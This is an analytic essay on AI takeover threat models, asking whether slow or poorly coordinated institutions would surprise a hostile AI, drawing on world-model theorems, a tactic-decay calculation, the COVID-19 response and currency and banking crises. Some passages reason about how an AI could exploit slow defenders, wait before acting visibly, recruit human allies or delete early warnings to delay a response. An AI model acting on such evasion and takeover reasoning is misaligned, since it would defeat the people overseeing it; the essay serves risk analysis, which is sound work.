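# Slow and Uncoordinated Institutions as Opponents of a Hostile AI

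## Why slow defenders might face a hostile AI with fewer surprises

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems would gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. This has never happened, and researchers disagree about whether it could. Discussions of it usually concern AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and choose and carry out their own steps toward a goal. Most current agents run on large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of writing and are then trained further on particular kinds of task.

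One argument against takeover turns on the people whom such an agent would have to defeat. It has four steps:

1. A takeover is unprecedented, so no AI can have practised a real one.
2. Most of the unfamiliarity would come from people, who would notice the attempt, adapt, and keep producing situations the AI had never met.
3. An agent that only carries out tactics learned in training fails once the situation stops resembling the training.
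4. A dangerous AI would therefore have to predict the results of actions nobody has tried, and language models, according to the sceptics, cannot do this.

A few terms make the steps easier to handle. *Novelty* is the degree to which a situation differs from those an agent learned from, so that its learned responses may fail. A *learned repertoire* is the set of tactics an agent can carry out from training, without working out new consequences in advance. A *world model* is an internal model that predicts what would follow from actions, including actions never tried. *Adaptive opposition* means defenders who notice an attack and change their behaviour in ways that affect whether it succeeds. (A defender who notices the attack and merely files a report does not count.)

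The objection is that step 2 overstates how much novelty people would supply if the defenders are slow or cannot settle who should act. For long stretches they would go on doing what they did before, so the AI would keep meeting situations much like those in its training. An AI with a large repertoire and a poor world model could then get further than the argument allows. People have looked to past emergencies for evidence on this before. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, written while COVID-19 was still spreading, drew lessons for AI risk from the response to it.

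*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates the ability to solve technical problems from the ability to act effectively where other agents respond. Given that distinction, sceptics can fairly ask anyone who proposes a scenario in which an AI successfully adapts to opposition to explain why it would have the abilities to do so. Their argument is narrower than it may seem, because an error can have very large consequences without involving any planning against people.

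### What a repertoire lacks

Ankit Maloo, in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, illustrates the difference between a repertoire and a world model with a workplace example. Somebody three weeks into a job needs feedback from an overloaded lead designer and asks a chatbot to draft the message. The draft is polite and says there is no hurry. A friend in finance approves of it. A colleague with three years at the company advises against sending it, because the designer sorts requests by urgency and will put this one at the bottom. He suggests asking her for fifteen minutes before Friday and naming the exact problem.

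The example also illustrates the objection to step 2 if the designer can change her habits. Suppose so many people claim Friday deadlines that she stops believing them. The message stops working for an employee who only memorised the colleague's wording. The colleague knows how she sorts her inbox and can probably work out what to send instead. But if the designer revises her habits only once a year, the memorised message works nearly as well as the colleague's understanding for most of that year.

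Ankit himself is sceptical of how well current language models handle human opponents. He argues that in trading, negotiation or litigation, a pattern stops holding because somebody acted on it and others noticed. Language models learn mostly from text and from people's ratings of single outputs, and seldom from environments in which opponents punish predictability. A human opponent can therefore probe a model, find a regularity and exploit it. He thinks that training models among self-interested agents who react and adapt would fix this, so he objects more to current training methods than to language models in general.

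Two of his examples complicate the argument. The first is Pluribus, a poker program that worked out how it would act with every hand it could hold and balanced its bets so that opponents could learn nothing from them. It coped with adaptive opponents without predicting how any particular one would adapt, which suggests that a good enough fixed strategy can sometimes replace a model of the enemy. Unlike poker players, though, real defenders can change the rules. The second example is programming, where the rules are explicit and nobody is countering the moves, and he expects language models to do well there. A computer break-in is much like a programming problem until a defender notices it, and then it starts to resemble poker. The comparison has practical importance because AI agents have already broken into real systems.

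Older evidence supports step 3, the claim that repertoires fail in novel situations. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes an AI system that learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bat a ball at bricks. When researchers shifted the paddle up or down by a few pixels, a change a human player would hardly notice, the system's performance collapsed. It had apparently learned patterns of pixels without any concept of a paddle. The system was far smaller than current language models, so the case shows how a repertoire can fail but is weak evidence of how often today's models fail this way.

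Mitchell also describes a scale, from Jacob Andreas of MIT, that makes the contrast less stark. At the bottom is a look-up table, which stores fixed answers to fixed questions. Next is a map of the solar system, which can show which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. Step 4 of the argument requires something close to the simulator. Something like an orrery might be enough against defenders who carry on as usual, since the AI would only need to know how things normally go.

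### Whether capable agents must have world models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award and ran Meta's AI research for years, is a prominent supporter of the claim that language models lack world models. He is building a company around AI that has them. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun thinks language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. In September 2026, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), he called language models too limited to endanger humanity and AI-run waves of cyberattacks unrealistic in the short term.

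On the other side, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict text learns a compressed and usable representation of the world behind the text. Mitchell quotes both men and reports a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether models trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Writing before the current models existed, she saw little evidence that language models contained detailed, simulator-like models of the world. Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and predictors of an environment's dynamics among the things people call world models. The takeover argument depends on whether the system can predict the consequences of its actions.

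*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves what any agent must have learned if it reliably succeeds at a wide range of goals, whatever its design. The environment consists of states, actions, and a probability of reaching each next state after each action. A goal may contain several sub-goals in sequence, and its depth, n, is the largest number of sub-goals in any one sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is a tolerated failure rate.

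They prove that the choices of any such agent contain a world model, and that an outsider can extract it without looking inside the agent. The method works by offering either-or goals. Imagine a robot and a door that sometimes sticks. The outsider gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways: the door opens on at most 30 of the next 50 pushes, or it opens on more than 30, and the robot's first move commits it to one of them. A competent robot takes the likelier option. The outsider then repeats the exercise with other thresholds, and the point at which the robot switches sides gives away how often the door opens. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

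√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

An outsider can recover a probability of one half to within about 0.11 from an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of depth 51, and to within about 0.05 at depth 201. So an agent that succeeds at longer goals must have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents pursuing only immediate, one-step goals need no world model. They also ran a small experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with low average error.

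The assumptions matter a good deal for defenders. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities must never change. The agent must see the full state and must not act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements on the agent and shows that success on a smaller set of goals is enough, but the environment must still stay fixed.

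This result rules out one sceptical position, that an agent could be good at long and varied tasks in such an environment with no world model at all. It does not show that any particular language model is good enough at such tasks for the result to apply. Richens and colleagues add that their result is about whether a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, and leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan.

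A sceptic could also object that the theorem assumes a fixed environment. People who adapt change the consequences of an action, and Richens and colleagues note that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge, including causal knowledge, than pursuing a new goal in an old one. This seems to me the right reply for a sceptic, but it only works if defenders change the environment during the operation. If they respond after it has ended, the AI faces something close to the theorem's fixed environment.

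The error bound allows the same agent (10% failure rate, depth 51) to misestimate a 1% transition probability by about 2 percentage points, twice the probability itself. Competent agents can therefore be badly mistaken about rare events, which may include improvised human responses.

### Speed and novelty

Institutions can be slow without being predictable, though people who call them slow often mean both. A response that is slow to take effect can still be novel, in that it differs greatly from anything the AI learned from.

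| | Familiar response | New response |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A bank blocks a stolen card within seconds. The AI meets little novelty but needs skill to get past the block. | Power-station staff disconnect the controls and improvise a way to run the site by hand. The AI meets a great deal of novelty, early enough to matter. |
| **Slow** | A company installs a published software fix months late. The AI meets little novelty, and the old tactic works in the meantime. | A parliament creates an agency with powers that no earlier body had. The AI meets a great deal of novelty, but only if its operation is still running. |

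A *playbook*, a response that defenders have prepared or used before, belongs in the top row on the left. Defenders can repeat it quickly, and an AI that has read about it can predict it. Making defenders faster by giving them playbooks may therefore raise the skill an attacker needs without making their responses much more novel. Slowness lowers the skill needed because it gives a clumsy agent time to fail, wait and try again, which would help the agent even if every eventual response were completely new to it.

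The effect of poor coordination on defenders' predictability is less clear. A *coordination failure* is a response weakened because the bodies that hold the information, the authority and the means do not act together. Such failures usually cause delays, but they can also add variety, since five agencies without a common plan may do five different things, some of which no one would have predicted. That variety could matter a lot to an attacker who has to control all five agencies, but it may not matter much to one who needs only one way in and can target the weakest.

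### Where the time goes

*Response lag* is the time from the start of a harm to an effective countermeasure. It has five stages. Take an AI agent that quietly redirects a hospital's payments to suppliers:

1. Noticing lasts until somebody sees that something is wrong, perhaps when a supplier complains. For network intrusions the corresponding measure is *dwell time*, how long an intruder is inside before anyone detects it.
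2. Attributing lasts until the hospital knows what is causing the harm: a clerical error, a dishonest employee or an outside agent.
3. Deciding lasts until somebody with the authority to do so chooses a response, such as freezing all payments.
4. Acting lasts until that response takes effect in the hospital.
5. Spreading the fix lasts until other hospitals with the same weakness have it too.

The last stage can take a long time even when the fix is public. The US cyber agency CISA keeps a list of *known exploited vulnerabilities*, software flaws that attackers are already using, and many organisations take months to fix them. The stages can also overlap. A hospital may freeze payments before it knows who is responsible, which saves time but risks stopping the wrong thing.

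*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reactive adaptation, which responds to harm as it appears, from proactive adaptation, which anticipates harm and starts before it occurs. The paper also sorts measures into three types: avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or less worthwhile, defence reduces the chance that the use causes harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. A compensation scheme for the hospital's suppliers is a remedy. It may be valuable, but it adds nothing to the novelty in step 2, because the agent's tactic works as well as before.

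### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders make changes that break a given tactic at a rate of r per day. An operation that relies on the tactic for T days meets about rT such changes, so a longer operation meets more of them. If the changes arrive at random and at a steady rate, a share e^(−rt) of an agent's tactics still works t days after the agent learned them, where e is about 2.718.

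Suppose a slow defender breaks any given tactic once every 200 days on average, so that r = 0.005 per day. Over a 12-hour operation, that averages 0.0025 changes per tactic. If the agent learned its tactics just before starting, 99.75% of them still work at the end. Over a two-year operation (730 days) against the same defender, the average is 3.65 changes per tactic, and about 2.6% of the original tactics survive. The objection to step 2 therefore looks right for the short operation, but during the long one the agent has to replace almost all of its original tactics.

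Even in a short operation, some tactics may be out of date, because t is measured from the day the agent learned the tactic. If the agent learned its repertoire 300 days before a 12-hour attack, only about 22% of it still works when the attack begins. An attack with five stages and one tactic for each stage would then succeed about once in 1,800 attempts. If the agent has ten independent tactics for each stage and can try them all, the chance of success rises to about 66%. A broad repertoire can therefore partly replace a world model if the failed attempts do not alert anyone.

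Fresh learning can have a similar effect on a long operation. If an agent replaced all its tactics every 90 days, at least about 64% of them would always work against this defender. But it would need a source of new tactics, and Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can learn during a task no faster than it interacts with its environment. Against slow institutions, the agent may have to wait to see what they do.

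The rate r also differs from response lag. A software company may need six months to produce each fix and still release one every week, because its staff work on many at once. The lag determines whether defenders can answer the current attack before it ends, while r measures how often an attacker's tactics stop working for any reason, including responses to earlier attackers.

Against real defenders, some tactics would fail sooner than the model predicts and others would last longer. Once defenders notice an attack, r may jump, and a single measure such as disconnecting a network can break many tactics at once. Other tactics, such as deceiving a tired employee, have worked for a very long time and hardly decay. The model also leaves out novelty that defenders do not create. An AI that had seized part of a country's power grid or payment system would face conditions that no training data describe,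 even if nobody had yet acted against it.

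## COVID-19 in early 2020

COVID-19 confronted nearly every government with the same fast-growing threat at the same time, and it left an unusually good record of who knew what and when. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports that 166 witnesses gave oral evidence on political decisions alone. The record lets us roughly date the stages of response lag and ask whether an opponent could have predicted the eventual responses.

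### From the first report to the lockdowns

People noticed the disease quickly. Lowry (2021), in *Truth and untruth about the origins of COVID-19*, quotes a House of Commons committee that dates the first report, from the Chinese city of Wuhan, to 31 December 2019. Lowry complains that the committee misdated the outbreak itself. The virus was certainly spreading before anyone reported it, so people took longer to notice it than the dates here suggest.

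HealthMap and BlueDot, two automated systems that scan news and other sources for signs of outbreaks, also flagged the Wuhan cases at the turn of the year. People were passing on warnings soon afterwards. Storyfa's *The email that alerted the UK's top scientists to Covid* reports that on 3 January Jonathan Van-Tam forwarded an alert about undiagnosed pneumonia in China to Chris Whitty, the UK government's chief medical adviser. The alert came from ProMED, an international email service for disease outbreaks.

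Scientists identified the cause almost as fast. They had the first genome sequence of the virus on 3 January and released it on 10 January, according to the UK government's *Chapter 1*, a technical account of the pathogen. Laboratories anywhere could then start designing tests and vaccines. The committee that Lowry quotes dates the first case outside China, in Thailand, to 13 January. Planet Radio's *Everything you need to know about the Covid-19 public inquiry starting today* records that the Chinese authorities closed off Wuhan on 23 January. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January but did not call the outbreak a pandemic until 11 March.

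Deciding what to do took far longer. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement as chair of the UK inquiry, Baroness Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". The governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast all knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the UK population. It had also become clear that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts could not cope with a pandemic. Yet the Prime Minister did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the UK government's emergency committee, until 2 March, according to Ben Ireland's *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes* (2025). On 16 March the UK government advised people to isolate when ill and keep their distance from others. A mandatory lockdown followed on 23 March.

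| Stage in the UK | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | First report from Wuhan, 31 December | Alert reaches Whitty, 3 January | 3 |
| Attributing | 3 January | Genome of the virus public, 10 January | 7 |
| Deciding on voluntary measures | 10 January | Advice to the public, 16 March | 66 |
| Deciding on a lockdown | 16 March | Lockdown, 23 March | 7 |

An automated warning that removed the first row altogether would have saved 3 days out of 83.

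Indecision accounted for only part of the 66 days. Officials knew early on that a dangerous virus existed, but not how much of it was already in the UK. The BBC, reporting on the inquiry's findings, notes that experts still did not know on 12 March how far the virus had spread. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it became clear only by 13 March that cases were several times higher than earlier estimates. The UK had to detect first that the disease existed and then that it was widespread at home, and weak testing slowed the second step.

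Accounts differ on how far this excuses the delay. The Cabinet Office (2024), the department that supports the Prime Minister, argued in its closing statement that all governments faced significant uncertainty. Another closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) rejected the claim that the UK could not have recognised the danger in time. Hallett sides mostly with the critics. She thinks the warning signs were there once scientists knew that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing much more serious illness in China than official reports showed. The governments also knew that their testing was inadequate, and leaving it that way was a decision.

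In the United States, testing went wrong in a different way. The kits that the CDC, the federal public health agency, sent to laboratories in early February contained a faulty component. Meanwhile, emergency approval rules kept many other laboratories from using their own tests until the Food and Drug Administration relaxed the rules on 29 February. That delay was a fairly pure coordination failure, since laboratories with the means to test needed permission from a separate regulator.

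American cases appeared in late January. According to *Effect of specific non-pharmaceutical intervention policies on SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, states and counties began to impose restrictions in early March, and the number of restrictions peaked in the week ending 11 April. *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic* dates firm federal action to 13 March, when the government declared a national emergency. Restrictions therefore took about another month to spread across the country.

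Other governments moved much faster on similar information. Taiwan was checking passengers on flights from Wuhan by 31 December, and South Korea approved a test for emergency use in early February. Both had fought dangerous coronaviruses (SARS in Taiwan in 2003 and MERS in South Korea in 2015) and had changed their rules and agencies afterwards. They were fast largely because they already had plans, and an attacker could have read much of those plans beforehand.

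### What a week of delay cost

Delay was harmful because infections were growing exponentially. If infections double every d days, waiting a week multiplies them by 2^(7/d), which is nearly four when the doubling time is 3.6 days.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses officially reported cases and deaths in England from 3 March to 1 June 2020 to simulate the same measures starting one or two weeks earlier. In the simulation, starting one week earlier cut confirmed cases by 74% and deaths by about 34,000, and starting two weeks earlier cut cases by 93%. Both percentages correspond to cases doubling roughly every 3.6 days. An earlier start could also have shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

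The inquiry relied on a different model, from Knock and colleagues in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They estimated that England's first wave killed 48,600 people up to 1 July 2020, and that locking down a week earlier could have reduced this to 25,600. The difference is the 23,000 deaths that made headlines when the inquiry reported in November 2025. The estimate for the earlier lockdown is very uncertain, with a 95% credible interval (the range that is 95% likely to contain the true value under the model) of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths. Locking down a week later would have led to 132,800 deaths, an increase of about 84,000, which is several times the number of deaths that locking down a week earlier would have prevented.

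The inquiry's executive summary said that modelling had "established" the reduction. In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, head of the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this word overstated the confidence anyone could have in the figure. He also pointed out that the summary described the wrong scenario. It attributed the 23,000 to an earlier mandatory lockdown alone, but Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist who had given the evidence, confirmed that the model also started the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

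Connah replied for the inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" had been too definitive, but that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence and did not change. That seems fair for the direction of the effect, though its size remains quite uncertain. The scenario the model actually used is arguably better for estimating the harm from response lag, because it moves the whole response forward by a week instead of replacing advice with compulsion.

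Knock and colleagues caution that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have caught the virus in the first. Public discussion mostly left this out. The governments would then have had to bring their autumn measures forward too, or the earlier lockdown would not have helped much.

A few days' difference in timing also mattered in models of other countries. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, reports a German model in which starting social distancing five days earlier or later changed cumulative cases at least threefold. In another model, acting five days late led to 351,874 cases by the end of April, compared with 40,991 when acting five days early.

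All these models rely on assumptions about how infections would have grown without the measures. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* instead compares places that acted at different times, and finds a smaller effect. Treated as a continuous variable, the timing of an order shifted the peak in cases and deaths by only about a day. Regions that acted late did have clearly later peaks, and the paper suggests that orders may work well only up to some threshold date. However, the study measured the date of the peak, which can stay much the same while the number of deaths changes a great deal.

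The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent only if its harm also grows exponentially, as it might if the agent kept copying itself to more computers. If the agent instead diverts a fixed sum from one hospital every day, a week of delay costs the hospital seven times that sum.

### Could an opponent have predicted the responses?

The first UK lockdown came slowly, but it was a new measure. Hallett finds that none of the four governments had anticipated or planned for a mandatory lockdown, and that they had no strategy for ending it when they imposed it. An opponent who had memorised the UK's pandemic plans would have been badly prepared for the lockdown on 23 March. This counts against the objection that slow defenders do little that is new, at least for an opponent still active after 83 days.

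An opponent who watched other countries would have done better. By 23 March China had closed off Wuhan and several European countries had imposed lockdowns. Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues found in *PNAS* in 2020 that governments tended to copy their neighbours' measures, which suggests that the first country to try something was harder to predict than those that followed. There were smaller examples in Britain. According to the BBC, Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on containing the virus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too much on London to lead.

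American states also ended up with similar measures. By the week ending 11 April, every county had closed its public schools, 98% of states had closed restaurants, gyms and cinemas, and 88% had ordered people to stay at home. Copying may not fully explain this, since officials who face the same virus and read the same advice may reach the same answer independently. An opponent could predict their response in either case. But copying also helps defenders by shortening the last stage of response lag, because a country that borrows a measure does not have to invent it.

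Hallett finds that the governments again acted too late in autumn 2020, even though scientists had forecast a second wave since early in the pandemic and testing and data were much better than in the spring. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, although the inquiry heard evidence that a short lockdown in September might have made the November one shorter or even unnecessary. In December the governments kept planning to relax restrictions for Christmas while the more transmissible Alpha variant spread, then reversed course when infections became critical. A third lockdown followed in January.

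Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, gives a later example in a comment on her post *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. When the Omicron variant appeared, countries including Canada and the UK banned some travel because the response was familiar and available. The variant was already spreading inside their borders, and it was known that such bans would not work by then.

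Poor coordination made the defenders less predictable. The UK government fought the virus under existing public health law instead of its general emergency powers. That allowed quick action, but it left each of the four nations responsible for its own measures, and by autumn those measures had diverged. Scotland used strict local restrictions early and avoided a nationwide lockdown that season. Wales imposed a short lockdown too late to do much good. Northern Ireland's government, divided by political disputes, extended its restrictions for a week, let them lapse for a week and then brought them back for two.

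That last sequence would have been hard to forecast, but it did not hinder the virus. The week's lapse was associated with a 25% rise in cases. Novelty hinders an attacker only when it interferes with something the attacker needs, and a confused defender may produce many surprises that don't. So variety that comes from poor coordination probably deserves less weight than variety that comes from people working out what would stop the attack.

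Vaccines were the clearest case of the second kind. Developers had candidate designs within days of the genome's release in January 2020, while governments were still deciding what to do in March. The designers could start early in large part because they did not need a cabinet to agree first. But a new countermeasure can exist for months before an opponent meets it in practice. The UK became the first country to start a vaccination programme in December 2020, about eleven months after the genome appeared, and trials and manufacturing took up most of that time. Vaccinating enough people took longer still, so the vaccine did not prevent the UK's January 2021 lockdown.

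### The argument over what this means for AI

Krakovna's original post, written in 2020, used the pandemic to question the common view that a "slow takeoff" would be safer than a sudden one. In a slow takeoff, which many people expect, AI transforms the world over years rather than overnight. (Takeoff means the growth of AI's abilities and effects, and need not involve a takeover.) She uses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A slow takeoff is supposed to be safer because people could learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious.

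She argues that COVID-19 offered all of these chances and that most institutions wasted them. Western countries had at least a month to stock up on protective equipment and build testing capacity, but most did not. In March, people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. Anyone who acted before there was a consensus risked seeming to overreact, and she expects the same with AI.

Her point about learning from experience is the most relevant to novelty. Governments had drawn lessons from SARS, but these did not carry over well to COVID-19, which behaved differently, notably in that people without symptoms could spread it. A takeover attempt would likewise be new to the people who had to stop it, and at least as unfamiliar to them as to the AI, although the argument against takeover concentrates on surprises for the AI.

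Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the response to COVID-19 had been poor but doubted that people could learn much about AI from it. He first argued that the pandemic had caused problems with no recent precedent, such as worldwide shortages of equipment, whereas the underlying causes of misbehaviour in AI systems should change little as the systems grow more powerful. Other readers answered that governments had failed even at problems they understood well. Shah agreed, and conceded that his argument did not explain the failure. Krakovna added that anyone could have foreseen a shortage of protective equipment in a respiratory pandemic. Shah still thought that some of the problems were new, such as deciding whom to exempt from the first long stay-at-home orders in most of the United States and how strict to make them.

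He also argued that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but it would be quick enough if people had years to decide what to do about AI. However, he thought AI might never produce the kind of obvious crisis that makes governments hurry.

Finally, Shah argued that AI safety work aims at prevention. Researchers hope to learn from the failures of weaker systems and keep dangerous ones from being deployed. He said he would be pretty pessimistic about any plan that relied on noticing failures in powerful systems and then quickly mobilising institutions. But step 2 of the argument against takeover, in which people adapt to an attempt already under way, relies on roughly that. Shah's optimism about AI therefore gives the step little support, and his pessimism about late mobilisation counts against it.

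Another reader thought that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly, whereas advanced AI would already be doing a lot of visible work in the economy. Krakovna partly agreed. She suggested that the response in 2020 was the better guide to a takeoff lasting months, and that the poor preparation before 2020 was the better guide to one lasting years. She has since found some hope in governments' response to Omicron, which was generally faster than their response to the original virus. Institutions may therefore get better at handling warnings that resemble earlier ones as they build up playbooks.

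*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, which was written later and covers the whole pandemic, forecasts a middling outcome as most likely. In its forecast, governments will not be competent enough to ban advanced AI or manage it really well, but the worst scenarios are also unlikely. A reply points out that the middling outcome might itself be extinction. COVID-19 cannot settle the matter, because the result of muddling through a pandemic is weak evidence about the result of muddling through a different threat.

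Sammy Martin drew a more hopeful lesson in 2020, claiming that people react strongly once they fear death. He called this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, from the Latin for "we who are about to die do not want to". The UK's response in March 2020 fits this claim fairly well. By the middle of the month advisers had told ministers to expect what Hallett calls an unconscionable number of deaths, and within about a week governments with no plan for a lockdown had imposed one. The autumn fits less well, because the governments still waited even though everyone knew by then what the virus could do.

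If Martin is right, the rate at which defenders break an attacker's tactics stays low for a long time and then jumps. This would be bad for an AI whose early moves visibly killed people, but would matter much less to one that did nothing frightening until it no longer needed to hide. An AI that had read about the pandemic might understand the advantage of waiting.

A virus cannot choose its timing, because it does not plan around its opponents. Mutation and selection produced variants that spread more easily, but did not time them to exploit holidays such as Christmas. The virus still did a striking amount of damage with no world model, against opponents who had its genome within days of the first report. But a virus only has to spread. It does not have to run a power grid or keep control of a government, so its success is much better evidence about a hostile AI's ability to cause harm than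 about its ability to take control.

An AI could also plan ways to lengthen the response lag. One reader of Krakovna's post expected that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to obstruct any effective response. It could interfere with the early stages of the response too. The virus could not have stopped Van-Tam's email of 3 January, but an AI agent with access to the health department's mail server might have deleted it.

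## Financial crises from 1992 to 2023

Currency speculators, unlike a virus, study the institutions that oppose them and choose when to act. In September 1992 they drove the British pound out of a European system of fixed exchange rates. The crises of 2007–08, 2020 and 2023 were mainly panics, in which many people tried to protect their own money at once, and which didn't require anyone to plan against the authorities. All four crises left good records of dates and amounts, which show how quickly the authorities acted and how hard their actions would have been to predict.

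### Sterling, September 1992

Members of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) promised to keep their currencies within set limits against one another, which in practice tied the pound to the German mark. Britain joined in October 1990 and left on 16 September 1992, "Black Wednesday", as OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023) recounts.

The Bank of England had two main ways to hold the pound up. It could buy pounds with its foreign currency reserves, or interest rates could go up, which makes pounds more expensive to borrow and more rewarding to hold. Everyone in the market knew about both. They also knew the economy was weak and many British households had variable-rate mortgages, so there had to be some interest rate at which the government would stop defending the pound.

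Suppose a speculator borrows £1 billion for a week and sells it for marks at the fixed rate. If the pound then falls by 10%, he needs only 90% of those marks to buy back the billion he owes. He keeps the rest, worth about £100 million at the old rate. If the pound holds, he buys it back at about the same price and loses only the week's interest. This ignores the interest he earns on the marks, which would reduce the cost of the bet. If i is the annual interest rate and d is the size of the fall, the bet makes money on average whenever the chance of a devaluation that week is above i/(52d).

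| Annual interest rate | Cost of borrowing £1 billion for a week | Chance of a 10% devaluation needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.9 million | 1.9% |
| 15% | £2.9 million | 2.9% |
| 100% | £19 million | 19% |
| 500% | £96 million | 96% |

At the interest rates Britain was willing to set on 16 September 1992, a speculator could expect to profit from betting against the pound even if he thought it would probably survive the week. Sweden was also defending a fixed exchange rate, and that day its central bank raised its overnight lending rate to 500%. At that rate, a speculator should expect to lose money unless a devaluation is almost certain. Sweden kept its fixed exchange rate until November, but no economy can bear such interest rates for long.

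Large reserves help much less against several speculators than against one. Suppose the Bank has £20 billion of reserves and six funds can each sell £4 billion. A fund that attacks alone, borrowing pounds at 10% annual interest, uses up a fifth of the reserves, gives up after a week and loses about £8 million. If all six attack, the reserves run out, the pound falls by 10%, and the funds make about £2 billion between them at the Bank's expense. Each fund therefore wants to attack if it expects the others to. They don't need to conspire, because any public sign of weakness can prompt them all to attack at the same time.

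In September 1992 there were several such signs. Finland had given up its fixed rate on 8 September, and Italy had devalued the lira the weekend before Black Wednesday. *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* cites a report by the Bank's dealers that the pound had traded below its ERM floor overnight. The authorities then responded roughly as anyone would have expected. The Bank bought pounds, and interest rates went from 10% to 12% and then 15% in a single day, according to The Herald's *John Major's government hid cost of Black Wednesday*. Britain left the ERM that evening.

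*Britain's Last Currency Crisis* reports that Britain spent $22 billion of its reserves, while The Herald reports that the Bank of England sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency over August and September. These totals may cover different periods or count different transactions. The loss was much smaller because the Bank got pounds in return. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) estimates the loss at £3.3 billion as of February 1994. Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* explains that the Treasury compared the reserves with what they would have been worth if the Bank had not intervened.

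The British authorities responded within hours, so response lag was not their problem. Acting faster may even have cost them more. The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn* reports that Treasury papers suggest ministers would have done better to withdraw immediately than to drain the reserves. Their responses were also highly predictable. Speculators had bet on Britain leaving the ERM, even though this was a drastic change to the rules.

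The speculators did not need a very good world model either. They could not know exactly how much the Bank had left in reserves or when ministers would stop defending the pound, but someone who can profit from a 2% chance of success can be badly wrong about both and still have reason to bet. A hostile AI could exploit a predictable defender in the same way if its failed attempts used few resources and nobody punished them. But it would seldom find such a convenient target. Britain had publicly promised to keep buying pounds at a fixed price, and the speculators wanted only money, which the Bank gave them by keeping that promise.

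### The Federal Reserve in 2007 and 2008

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, publishes transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings after about five years. The transcripts show what officials believed before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

Losses on American mortgages were already disrupting markets by August 2007. IOL's *Fed missed warning signs in 2007* quotes Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, saying on an emergency call on 10 August that there was "no indication" of funding pressure at the major, more diversified institutions. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of September 18, 2007* shows the committee discussing ways to stabilise money markets. In December the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, still expected no insolvency or near insolvency among major financial institutions.

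Economists later decided that a recession had begun that same month, as the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed's struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014) reports. On 9 January Bernanke thought a recession might come soon. The Fed did act on the danger it saw, cutting its main interest rate by more than half in the first four months of 2008. In March it used emergency powers from the 1930s to rescue Bear Stearns, an investment bank, as Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014) reports.

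Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The committee met the next morning and voted unanimously to leave its interest rate at 2%. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008) record that most participants still expected a gradual recovery in 2009, and that staff had barely changed their forecast for the rest of 2008. The committee noted that it should be ready to reverse its earlier rate cuts in good time. Bernanke thought policy was "looking actually pretty good". In the last quarter of the year, the economy shrank at an annual rate of more than 8%.

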